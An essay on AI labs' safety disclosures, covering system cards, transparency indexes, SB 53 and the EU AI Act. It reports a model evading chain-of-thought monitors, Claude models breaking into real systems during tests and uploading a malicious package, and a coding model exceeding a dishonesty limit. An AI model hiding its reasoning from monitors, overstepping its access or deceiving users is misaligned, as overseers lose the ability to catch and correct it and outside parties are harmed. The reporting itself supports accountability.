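Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how its alignment tests related to training. OpenAI also added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Its *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published on launch day, gives the good alignment results without that caution. Enthusiasts judge a model within hours, so many had probably moved on by the time OpenAI added it.

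The same summary is also evidence that OpenAI does not bury bad news. OpenAI begins the fifth of its seven points by stating that Astra's "monitorability has decreased". OpenAI tries to catch misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Astra was better than Sol at controlling those notes and less likely to put incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

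Astra's ability to evade monitoring also affects how to interpret a result two points earlier in the summary. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. To use invented numbers, if Sol misbehaved 100 times and OpenAI caught 90 cases, while Astra misbehaved 60 times and OpenAI caught 45, flags would fall by half but misbehaviour by only 40%. OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when researchers asked it to, so the real effect may be far smaller. OpenAI did not connect the two points in the launch-day summary, but in the revised card it advises readers to consider the limits of its monitoring alongside the alignment results.

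Fans are probably not the main reason for the emphasis on alignment. OpenAI's pitch that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence" should appeal most to people with work to delegate. A lab selling to businesses has a reason to overstate a model's safety, whereas critics of Mythos accused Anthropic of overstating the danger.

The labs put safety information in different places in their latest launches. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a safety section after the performance sections, just before prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also puts its main safety section near the end, but includes a paragraph on safety in the introduction. Google covered Argon's safety in a separate post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published two hours after the launch post. Readers who stop at the headline scores will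 miss most of this material, but it is easy to find.

### Grading the labs from outside

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), one of two independent indexes that compare what companies disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company describes its training data or lets outsiders test a model before release. Most companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in 2023. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5, while Meta's halved.

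Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. The index also covers much more than risk. Thirty-four of its indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, so a company could improve its score a great deal without disclosing anything more about risk.

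The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and forum users pay little attention to business software. But comparing these companies with the others doesn't isolate the influence of fans, because business customers ask for documentation, and companies that aren't racing to build the most capable models may have fewer secrets. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to incentives shared by the whole industry.

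The open-weight labs' scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that enthusiasts reward openness in general. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential of these labs, averaged 30. Members of r/LocalLLaMA can download open-weight models and do what they like with them, and that may be the kind of openness they care about most.

The other index concentrates on safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. These are the overall grades and the two most relevant areas:

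| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The three leading labs did better on sharing information than on assessing risk. A lab can be quite open about testing that the reviewers consider inadequate, and a fuller report wouldn't improve the testing.

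The grades depend heavily on judgment. Each expert decided how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. One of the ten information-sharing indicators gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company could publish excellent system cards and still lose marks on both.

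The reviewers also concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This complaint is broader than any of the four distortions, and the reviewers don't identify which audience the messages were for.

### What the law now requires

Until recently, system cards were voluntary in the United States. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. In that report, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework for assessing and managing these risks. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about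 catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes.

These rules partly address each distortion. A 22-day gap like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would now probably break the law if the preview counted as a deployment. Whether OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 held up would depend on how much computing went into the model, because the law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations instead of the developer's opinion of what is advanced. The framework also makes it harder for a lab to pretend it never ran a test. If a lab has said in advance that it will test whether its models can help with bioweapons, readers know to look for that result.

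But the report can be a summary, and a company can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. "Catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab that found that its chatbot flattered users or encouraged emotional dependence would usually not have to report it under this law.

The European Union relies more on regulators than on public reports. Under the AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must publish a summary of their training data, but the Act doesn't require a public system card. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice give the AI Office a detailed safety report and, where necessary, publish a shorter version. Readers on Reddit or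 LessWrong may therefore never see the full report.

The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. A month's delay cost the lab in the earlier example $6 million, so a lab that cared only about the fine would ship and pay it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

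A legal minimum for safety reports reduces the influence of everyone who wants a lab to disclose less. Fans, investors and salespeople can still affect a report's length and wording, but not whether it exists. Competitors have to meet the same minimum, so a lab doesn't fall behind by complying. However, labs may treat the minimum as the target and cut whatever the law doesn't require.

xAI's record suggests that deadlines with legal force work better than promises. In May 2025 the company missed a deadline it had set itself for a finished safety framework, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared that it complied with the law. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had come out on launch day in November, before the law required it. The company may have been preparing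 for the law, which the governor had already signed, or responding to the criticism of Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though its reviewers thought they still had "weak teeth".

### Labs that published bad news, and readers who wanted more

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued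 their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

This disclosure is some of the best evidence against the claim that labs shape their safety reports to please an audience. A model that can break into a real company may impress some fans, but a misconfigured test doesn't make the lab look good. Anthropic also probably told the public more than California required. The state's incident reporting rules mainly cover deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, and the reports go to a government office.

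Anthropic had reasons other than candour to come forward. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in nine days earlier, so people were already asking whether other labs had similar problems, and the organisations that Claude had broken into might have gone public first. Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

Regulators gave labs a reason to avoid these disclosures. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News (October 2026). Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. If labs become more guarded about such incidents, fear of investigation will be a more likely reason than discussion on Reddit.

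Safety-minded readers put pressure on labs in the other direction. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had set a 50% limit for dishonesty on a test and then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI had published the score and argued that dishonesty mattered less in a coding model, but it hadn't directly acknowledged that the model exceeded the company's limit, so readers had to compare two documents to find out.

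The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who posts as thezvi, works through the system cards for nearly every major release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days after the launch, he reviewed Anthropic's latest card and, under one heading, accused the company of gaslighting readers about a risk from autonomous models. Ten days later he covered OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said he skips much of what labs include in case something goes wrong, because it looks exactly as one would expect.

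A finding is hard to hide in a long card that many people read, even if each of them skips a lot. If each reader has only a 2% chance of noticing a particular paragraph, there is a 13% chance that 100 readers will all miss it, and about a one in 25,000 chance that 500 will. Burying a finding can still keep most people from hearing about it, unless a reader who notices it has a large following.

### Why a late report says little about fans

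People who want a model sooner have no reason to object to a safety report that comes with it. Fans can therefore make a report late only indirectly, by getting the lab to launch before the report is ready. They might also lead a lab to leave something out if it fears their reaction, as a lab might after the row over Fable 5. To show either effect, the evidence has to connect fans to the launch date or to the omission.

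Most of the gaps have simpler explanations than the influence of enthusiast communities. Google said it saved its detailed reports for general release, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't advanced enough to need one, though both explanations were convenient for the companies. A rival's launch can also leave a lab too little time for testing and writing. Eight days after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that it would need "additional time for safety testing before major launches". Other labs may have had too few people working on safety, or lawyers who preferred to publish less.

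GPT-4.1 fits the fan explanation especially badly. OpenAI released it first to developers, without the kind of consumer launch that enthusiasts follow most closely, and gave it no system card. People had been trying to guess Astra's release date from stray posts by OpenAI staff, and that model came with a long card on the first day. If fans were the main cause of missing reports, Astra would have been more likely than GPT-4.1 to launch without one.

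Drafts would be much better evidence than dates, because a lab's editing history could show when a passage was cut from a safety report, who asked for the change and whether they were worried about fans, customers or a lawsuit.
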